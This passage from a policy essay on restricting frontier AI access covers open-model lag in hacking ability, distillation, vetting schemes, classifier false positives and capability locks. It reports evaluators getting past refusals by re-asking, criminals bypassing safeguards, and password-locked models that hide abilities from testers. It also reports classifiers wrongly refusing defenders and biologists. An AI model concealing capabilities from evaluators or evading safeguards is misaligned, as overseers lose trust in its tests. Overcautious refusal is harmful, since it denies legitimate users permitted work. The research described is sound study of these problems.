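His conclusion is more moderate than his title. He accepts that licences, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone could audit them. He prefers letting weights circulate and building checks into the chips that run them. He admits that a government could use those checks to watch researchers or deny computing power to its opponents, so his plan would remove one point of control but might create another.

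### Freedom to inquire and the right to compute

The fourth argument is about freedom and would matter even if wide access made nobody safer. People should be able to ask questions, write software and publish what they learn without first getting permission. When a provider checks identities and keeps logs, it can see what a journalist or a patient asked, and people who know this may decide not to ask. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids this monitoring, both for people like these and for someone planning an attack.

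The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that some safety research needs. The essay also appeals to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to licences that rest on a forecast of superintelligence. It is weaker against limits on hacking tools, because AISI has now measured what the models can do, and democracies routinely restrict things that let one person endanger many others.

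Some US state legislators want to put a version of this freedom into law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) criticised the act for its vague rules and lack of penalties. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

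State politics has since become less friendly to large computing projects. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that only about 11% of data-centre bills for the 2026 sessions would create or increase incentives for construction, compared with 32% in his review a year earlier. Local worries about the environment and quality of life have contributed to the change. These bills concern data centres rather than access to models, but they make it harder to win support for a broad right to compute.

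Even a stronger law of this kind would cover only some controls on AI, because a state cannot override a federal export control, and a limit on government power does not require a private company to accept a customer. Montana's act would not have helped a foreign accountant in the state whom the federal order of June 2026 barred from Fable 5. It would be more useful to a resident whom the state tried to stop from running an open-weight model on a home computer.

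## How much safety a restriction buys

Supporters of restriction and supporters of wide access disagree partly about how long a restricted ability stays out of everyone else's reach. If rivals needed ten years to match a restricted model, many people would accept some risk of political misuse in exchange for the delay. If rivals need only a few months, the protection soon ends, and the main lasting effect is the advantage gained by those who got the model early. A bank that used it to fix its software in April may still be safer in December than a competitor that had to wait, even if both can download an equally good model by then. A short delay therefore makes it more important to know how the gatekeeper chose the early users.

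### How far behind open models are

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two measures of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The forward-looking gap is the delay a restriction provides, but estimating it requires a forecast, so most published figures measure the backward-looking gap.

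The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best models by four months in general ability. It combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

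Open models may lag closed ones by more than six months, because they tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't tune them for, and because the leading companies do not always release their strongest models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap may be shrinking, however. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that with each generation, open models took half as long to match that era's first closed model.

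AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. One of AISI's two measures was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. CAISI (2026), AISI's US counterpart, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

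The second measure was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

Safeguards hardly slowed the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it did not get as far.

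AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The timing depends on how large the jump was.

### What Anthropic held back

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploitation, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw.

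Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap looked smaller in some earlier comparisons because testers used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

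The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more partly because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

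This supports the case for restriction, because the skill that had clearly improved sharply was the one an attacker needs to turn a flaw into a break-in. It also suggests that, with enough money, defenders outside the programme could have found many of the same flaws using older models. For a small software project, the credits may have been as valuable as the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

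Keeping a model's weights private does not stop rivals from learning from it. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and uses them to train another. The developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

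Distillation is common and legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competitors. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that Anthropic had earlier reported more than 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

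Those numbers measure the companies' effort, but not how much they gained. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither account includes evidence that would settle the matter, such as a comparison of the same model trained with and without answers from American models. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

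Exploiting software flaws may be one of the harder abilities to copy from another model. When CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target. The best closed models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models block many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their outputs sees few examples of it.

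A developer can also build the skill without distillation. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in August, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier, although both use the same base model. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai attributed its hacking gains to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Stopping all distillation would therefore probably lengthen the gap but not make it permanent.

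### From Mythos Preview to an open model

AISI has run restricted, public and open-weight models on The Last Ones, so their results can be compared by date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the GPT-5.5 result.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic chose | 3 | 22 |
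| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards on | 2 | – |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone who downloaded it | 0 | 11 |
| 16 July (weights due by 27 July) | Kimi K3 | Anyone, once the weights were out | 1 | 17 |

After 16 days, a second company had a model that could finish the attack. After 100 days, so could an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had scheduled for release by day 111. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between one success and three could be luck, but Kimi K3's lower average suggests it had not caught up. An attacker may need only one success, although the nine failures would probably set off alarms on a monitored network.

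Open models will probably take much longer to match Mythos Preview in every area. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, trailed closed models by six to seven months. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so that lag puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, the trend would reach its level in November 2026. Open models following six or seven months behind would reach that level in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch's confidence interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend gives a wider range of 9 to 20 months. The calculation assumes that progress in open models does not speed up.

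Defenders used some of this time well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. The tests show that a similar ability had reached a downloadable model within about seven months, though they used different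 fixes and so don't show that the two models are equally good. An organisation that finds hundreds of flaws during a head start but takes months to deliver the fixes could lose much of the benefit.

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for a fixed period, giving it to selected security partners first and withholding the weights for two weeks. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's registration requirements for their strongest hacking models as permanent. Two weeks is very little time to fix anything, but users without early access at least knew how long they would have to wait.

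### Defenders without access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*. Hugging Face complained that they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

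GLM-5.2 had been out for only a month. If the break-in had come in May, the team would have had to use a weaker open model. A security consultant told Axios that within about a week of the model's release, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Security researchers had met similar refusals when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected anything remotely related to security, even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It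 estimated that they affected under 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and a security team could have a far higher share of its work refused.

The US government's nationality order then led Anthropic to take Fable offline altogether. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings about the disputed safeguard bypass, said the prompts supported defensive work. Because the evidence consists of individual complaints and one well-documented emergency, it shows that defenders are harmed but not how much.

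Until an open model can do the same work, a restriction holds back attackers, but it also leaves defenders outside the programme without a good substitute. Once an open model catches up, both groups can use it. If that happens sooner, the restriction provides less protection but also does less harm to excluded defenders, so the length of the gap alone can't show whether the restriction was worthwhile.

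### Missing data

To judge that, researchers would need to know how many attacks the delay prevented, but none of these studies estimates that number. Nor do they compare break-ins at Glasswing members with those at similar organisations outside Glasswing, or count the applicants that Anthropic turned down. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gave early access to the organisations where it would prevent the most harm.

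A controlled comparison could separate the value of Mythos Preview from the value of the credits. Two equally skilled teams would search the same software for bugs on the same budget, one with Mythos Preview and the other with an older public model. Counts of fixed bugs cannot separate the model's value from that of the credits, and they also omit how many users installed the fixes and how quickly.

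The measured gaps cover general ability and hacking. AISI cautions against generalizing its results to other capabilities, so they do not show how long a restriction on biological abilities would last. The delay for the strongest hacking ability AISI has reported is also still unknown, because none of these measurements cover Zero Energy, the harder range that OpenAI's Astra models solved.

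## Whether an API gate can sort users by risk

A head start does the most good if defenders get it and attackers do not. A provider cannot observe through an API gate whether a user is a defender or an attacker. It can check a payment card, a passport, a company's certificates and the wording of a request, and it has to guess the user's intentions from those.

### Following one request

A security engineer who hears of a flaw in her hospital's patient-records software might ask a model to write a program that exploits it, so that she can test whether the hospital's server is vulnerable. A criminal who planned to lock the records and demand a ransom could send exactly the same request.

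A user first needs an account, usually a paid one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that reduces refusals for security professionals but excludes users on the free plan. OpenAI also requires a paid plan from individuals who apply to Daybreak, its equivalent. A payment shows only that somebody has a working card, though it makes returning after a ban more expensive.

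Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. To verify an account, OpenAI may ask for a selfie and an original government ID from a supported country, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. These checks tie the account to a person the police could find, which should deter some criminals. But OpenAI can't tell from them what that person plans to do, and a gang can recruit someone with a clean record. People can also fail the checks for reasons unrelated to risk. In the OpenAI forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia, a supported country, reported about ten failed attempts with an ID card and a passport.

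Individual Daybreak members must also register a physical security key. A criminal who cannot pass the checks may try to steal a verified account, and the key makes that harder.

The engineer must then choose a tier. Anthropic's Defense Access covers responding to attacks and confirming that a vulnerability is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Her request falls between the two. To get the higher tier, a small testing firm without an accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. This evidence measures professional standing, and a criminal front and an honest firm that opened six months ago are both less likely to have it.

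A third tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". An application from a grid operator in another country would therefore depend partly on the US government's judgment.

OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On GPT-6.2 Astra, it reduces refusals only for Red members. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception. Anthropic includes Claude Mythos 5.2 even in Defense Access, with safeguards relaxed to suit the tier. An independent researcher whose documents are in order could therefore get fewer refusals on Anthropic's most capable models but not on OpenAI's. The evidence about the researcher would be the same, but the companies would have made different judgements about how much risk to accept.

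Some of the criteria do not measure risk. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which measures usefulness and probably favours large, well-known firms. Its separate biology scheme is for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI", according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. A service agreement gives OpenAI a contract to enforce, but being a customer does not make a laboratory safer.

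Even so, applicants have more ways to get access than they did in April. Only about 40 organisations were then getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding levels of verified access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

A classifier examines the engineer's request only after all this. If she uses Fable 5 without verification, the classifier will probably flag the request. In the app, she then sees a notice and gets an answer from the latest Claude Opus model, which is weaker than Fable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API by default returns a refusal with a reason and a category, although developers can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. The classifier classifies the text by its subject and apparent purpose, but it cannot check that the server belongs to the hospital.

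Classifiers are at least hard to bypass. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. Anthropic also said that AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts "assessed as higher risk". It does not explain how OpenAI assesses accounts or whether the company tells their owners the result. Two engineers could send the same request and get different answers without either learning why.

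The provider usually keeps a record, whatever the engineer receives. Anthropic requires members of its verification scheme to accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption. Records help it detect an attacker who splits a job into many harmless-looking requests. If Anthropic sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". OpenAI says its own identity and use checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

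### Why most of the people stopped are innocent

Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A check catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else.

| | Malicious users | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,901 |

The check stops nine in ten attackers, but more than 99% of the people it stops are innocent because innocent users far outnumber attackers. For even half of the people stopped to be malicious, the check could stop only about one in 11,000 innocent users.

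Whether it is acceptable to stop 9,999 legitimate users along with 90 attackers depends on what happens to those users. Giving them answers from a slightly weaker model may be justified, but closing accounts they need for work is much harder to defend. A provider that assumed everyone it stopped was an attacker would be wrong about almost all of them.

Appeals can repair most of this damage, but they also let some attackers back in. If all the stopped users appealed, and a second review were as accurate as the first check but made its mistakes independently, about 9,900 innocent users would regain access and 100 would stay locked out. Nine of the 90 attackers would also regain access. If only one user in twenty appealed, about 9,500 innocent users would stay locked out, however accurate the review was. A provider therefore has to make appeals easy to find and use as well as accurate.

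The assumed catch rate is close to a published one. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but these figures measure requests rather than people and exclude OpenAI's other safeguards. The rate of wrongful stops is harder to find. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is the share of Fable 5 sessions switched to a weaker model, and it includes switches for both dangerous and harmless requests.

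*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a higher rate from an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, which found that Fable 5 switched models on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's index of economically useful work. None of those requests came from an attacker. But the tasks may involve biology or security more often than ordinary use does, so the 8% can't be assumed to apply to the public.

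Biology gives a better idea of how many early blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If those tests resemble ordinary use, about six in seven of the earlier blocks were on questions that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later, such as how to interpret a lab result. Fable still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists need vetted access.

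A provider can also tighten its restrictions for reasons other than new evidence of danger. After the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, the company worked with the government on a classifier that blocked the disputed technique, though it maintained that the technique involved only routine defensive work.

To measure wrongful blocking, an auditor would need a random sample of blocked requests from the providers' records and specialists to judge whether each request should have been blocked. To test whether a scheme treats countries fairly, the auditor would also need the providers' records of approval rates for similar applicants from different countries.

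### What a stopped user can do

Fable 5 users find out immediately when a request triggers a classifier, but people who apply for vetted access can learn less. Anthropic emails its decision, aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier in the meantime.

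OpenAI's process is more opaque. If an individual's verification fails, the system might not offer another attempt. OpenAI says support staff cannot override the result or "provide details about the checks behind the result". Disclosing those details could help forgers, but an honest applicant cannot correct a mistake without knowing what it was. Neither company's help pages offer rejected applicants an independent review, so both schemes fall short of contestability as defined earlier.

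OpenAI has already made at least one such mistake. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and said the error was its own, but told those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a forum user describes losing access one day after approval, with no explanation. The same fault may or may not have been the cause.

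More data exist on ordinary account bans, at least at Anthropic. From January to June 2025, the company banned about 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed around 1,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The campaign group No AI Lockout cites the company's figures for the second half of that year as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period.

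A low success rate for appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that the reviews were superficial. The number of appeals is also hard to interpret. Only about one banned account in twenty appealed in early 2025, and fewer did later that year. Spammers with hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal, but some innocent users probably gave up too. The question has become more pressing as bans have increased. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, more than 16 times as many as in the same months of 2025.

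### Excluding companies by who owns them

Anthropic already barred customers in some regions, such as China, but some were getting around the ban through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. One observer quoted in Daily Tribune (2025) called the new rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

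One reason Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives for restricting sales is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to resist. On this view, a customer with good intentions is still a risk.

Ownership is a rough guide to that risk. A Chinese-owned hotel chain that uses Claude to answer guests' emails would lose access, while a chip designer with a 49% Chinese shareholder would keep it. Excluding a whole group also affects many innocent people, even when the group is more dangerous than average. Suppose 50,000 of the million users in the earlier example work for firms under one country's ownership, and they include 50 of the 100 malicious users. That group is ten times as risky as the average, but excluding it would stop 999 innocent users for every malicious one, compared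 with 111 for the original check. The malicious users would also have the strongest motive to hide who owned their firms. Anthropic accused two Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through millions of exchanges, even though neither was supposed to have access.

The US government's order of June 2026 was based on nationality, which is an even cruder proxy for risk because it would exclude a foreign engineer who has worked for an American hospital for twenty years. Location is the easiest of the three to fake.

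The exclusion had a second purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), Anthropic described it as a step to stop a US adversary from advancing in AI and threatening national security. Amodei had publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. Excluding a whole country's companies makes more sense for this purpose, but it means Anthropic is making foreign policy, which is normally a government's job.

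The rule has one of the four warning signs of political control, since it depends on who a customer is. It is not secret, because Anthropic published both the threshold and its reasons. But under the rule itself, an excluded firm can regain access only through a change of owner, not through an inspection or a promise of good conduct.

### Limits on building rival models

Fable 5's limits on helping people build language models became notorious because Anthropic at first hid them, but critics also objected to the limits themselves. The limits apply to work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. In the system card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development in general and about helping other developers build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It says it is uncertain how serious these risks are, and notes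 that its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models.

The classifier enforces the ban on competition more closely than it addresses either safety concern. If the concern is weak safeguards, a rival with strong ones should be able to get an exemption, but the system card's explanation mentions none. The concern about the pace of AI development also applies to Anthropic, whose own research adds to that pace and which uses the same underlying model in its engineering work.

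Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden version strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman reported. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that researchers working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic expected its classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research, so his fear may have been exaggerated.

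In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard proposed reversing the rule, so that the company with the best model would agree not to use it for cutting-edge AI research, while everyone else could. Rivals would catch up, but in his view the frontier would not advance. This would spread power more widely than Anthropic's rule does, but it would work only until a rival caught up. The new leader would then have to accept the same restriction. The proposal would also give developers with poor safeguards more help than they get now.

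Anthropic made the limits visible in June but kept them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which had called the hidden limits damaging, accepted that the company was within its power to use visible filters for security and biology. Willison welcomed the openness but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals. A developer who hits a visible limit can switch to another model, but visibility doesn't show whether the limit protects the public or Anthropic's market position.

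### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also cut off a whole product and everyone who uses it. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Elon Musk's SpaceX had announced in June that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported.

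OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains why OpenAI decided to cancel its contract with Cursor. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the maximum the contract allowed, but withheld future models, including Astra, from Cursor in the meantime.

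If the account of Musk's companies is accurate, it is a good reason for distrust, and past conduct is better evidence of risk than nationality. But the conduct was the owner's, and OpenAI praised Cursor's work and did not accuse it of anything. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because SpaceX competes with it through xAI's Grok models. A company that cared only about safety might have asked for audits or stricter monitoring before ending the contract, though it might also have doubted that a partner with this record would cooperate.

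The notice contains no demand that SpaceX could meet to keep its access and the contract, so it lacks the strongest sign of political control, the use of access as leverage. Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in the dispute, but they had to choose another model or another way to reach OpenAI's.

Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier, in 2025. It sharply reduced another coding tool's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the tool, Windsurf, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. In both cases, a product risked losing access to models because a competitor of the supplier had bought it or planned to.

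Contracts currently decide most of these disputes. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Unless the law imposes a duty of equal treatment, as some reformers propose, a business that builds on someone else's model is protected only by the notice period it negotiated.

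## Whether a capability can be locked inside a model

An API gate cannot control access to a model once its weights are public, so a developer whose model has one dangerous ability must either release that ability with the rest or withhold the whole model. A capability lock could offer a third choice. For example, anyone could download the model, but only vetted laboratories could use its knowledge of virology.

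Researchers have tried three designs for restricting a capability. The developer can make it available only to someone with a key, confine it to a removable part of the model, or train a separate version without the dangerous material. The models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest open-weight models.

### Locks that open with a key

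The simplest way to lock a capability is to require a password in the user's request. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models with this kind of lock to find out whether safety testers could miss a hidden ability. They trained a capable model to give good answers when the password appeared and to copy a much weaker model's answers when it did not. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion, so anyone without the password would have thought it was bad at coding.

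The lock was weak, since a small amount of further training without the password restored most of the hidden ability in coding and maths. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. In a simpler test, further training also unlocked models that had the lock from the start of their training, though it took two to four times as much data.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a method they call authorization alignment, which makes the model refuse openly instead of answering badly. The key is a string of ten random tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), which an authorised user puts in the instructions that precede a conversation. Training uses pairs of answers, one detailed and one a refusal. It favours the refusal when a medical question comes without the key, and the detailed answer in all other cases.

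The version built on Meta's Llama 3 8B answered or refused correctly 99.8% of the time, and all its errors were answers it should have refused. The figure fell to 94.8% when the team locked only facts about a tenth of a set of invented authors. A model with no lock would have scored 90.9% on that test, because most of the questions were supposed to be answered. Random wrong keys never opened either lock, but Liu and colleagues' robustness test covered only guessing. Since the key is just text, someone with the weights may be able to train the model to behave as if the key were present.

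*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a key that is not part of the input text. The key is a list of swaps that an authorised user applies to about 5% of the model's parameters. The swaps rearrange the parameters' values without changing them, and the resulting model has extra abilities. A developer cannot add this lock to a finished model, because rearranging its parameters would wreck it, so the training has two stages.

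In the first stage, both arrangements learn from ordinary text, in a way that teaches the public one to rely little on the movable parameters. In the second, the keyed arrangement learns the private material. Only the movable parameters change, and training minimises

L = L_private + β × R

where L_private is the keyed model's error on the private material, R measures how far the public model's behaviour has drifted, and β sets how heavily drift counts.

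This lock survived the tests that defeated passwords. The team hid 400 invented biographies in a model and then trained the public arrangement on half of them, but it learned only that half and revealed nothing about the rest. Having 90% of the key was hardly more useful than having none. But the team tried to extract only these invented facts, and a broad skill might leak even if isolated facts do not. The team also offers no mathematical proof that the lock is secure.

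### Abilities in a removable part

Training normally spreads what a model learns across all its parameters. Each example produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to block some of these corrections so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes a reserved part of the network. The developer can then delete that part, which removes most of the model's ability in that subject.

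The reserved part of a model tends to absorb related material that nobody labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one place in a model, that place also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This is useful for safety, because people who sort training data will miss some dangerous documents, but it also means that a developer does not fully control what the lock covers.

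In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much further training as restoring it after a standard technique that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. The researchers point out that one training run yields two models, one with the knowledge and one without, and that a developer could give the complete model to trusted users for work such as medical research or defence against biological attacks.

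Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several locks at once. Each layer of their model has a core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a company's private code. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in)

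where h_in is the layer's input, each E is a module's contribution, and each m is 1 if the user may have that ability and 0 if not. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from a single training run. The switches also work as dials. Raising an m gradually from 0 to 1 brings the ability back gradually and leaves the core abilities unchanged, so a provider could give one customer a slightly weaker virologist than another.

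Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much a lock removes. They find how much training an ordinary model needs to match the locked model on a subject, then divide that by the total training the ordinary model received. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. In small models, the ratio for a removed subject stays well above 0, because much of what these models learn from any text is general language. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

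The method did best when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, the locked subjects in an 800-million-parameter model had a ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled documents.

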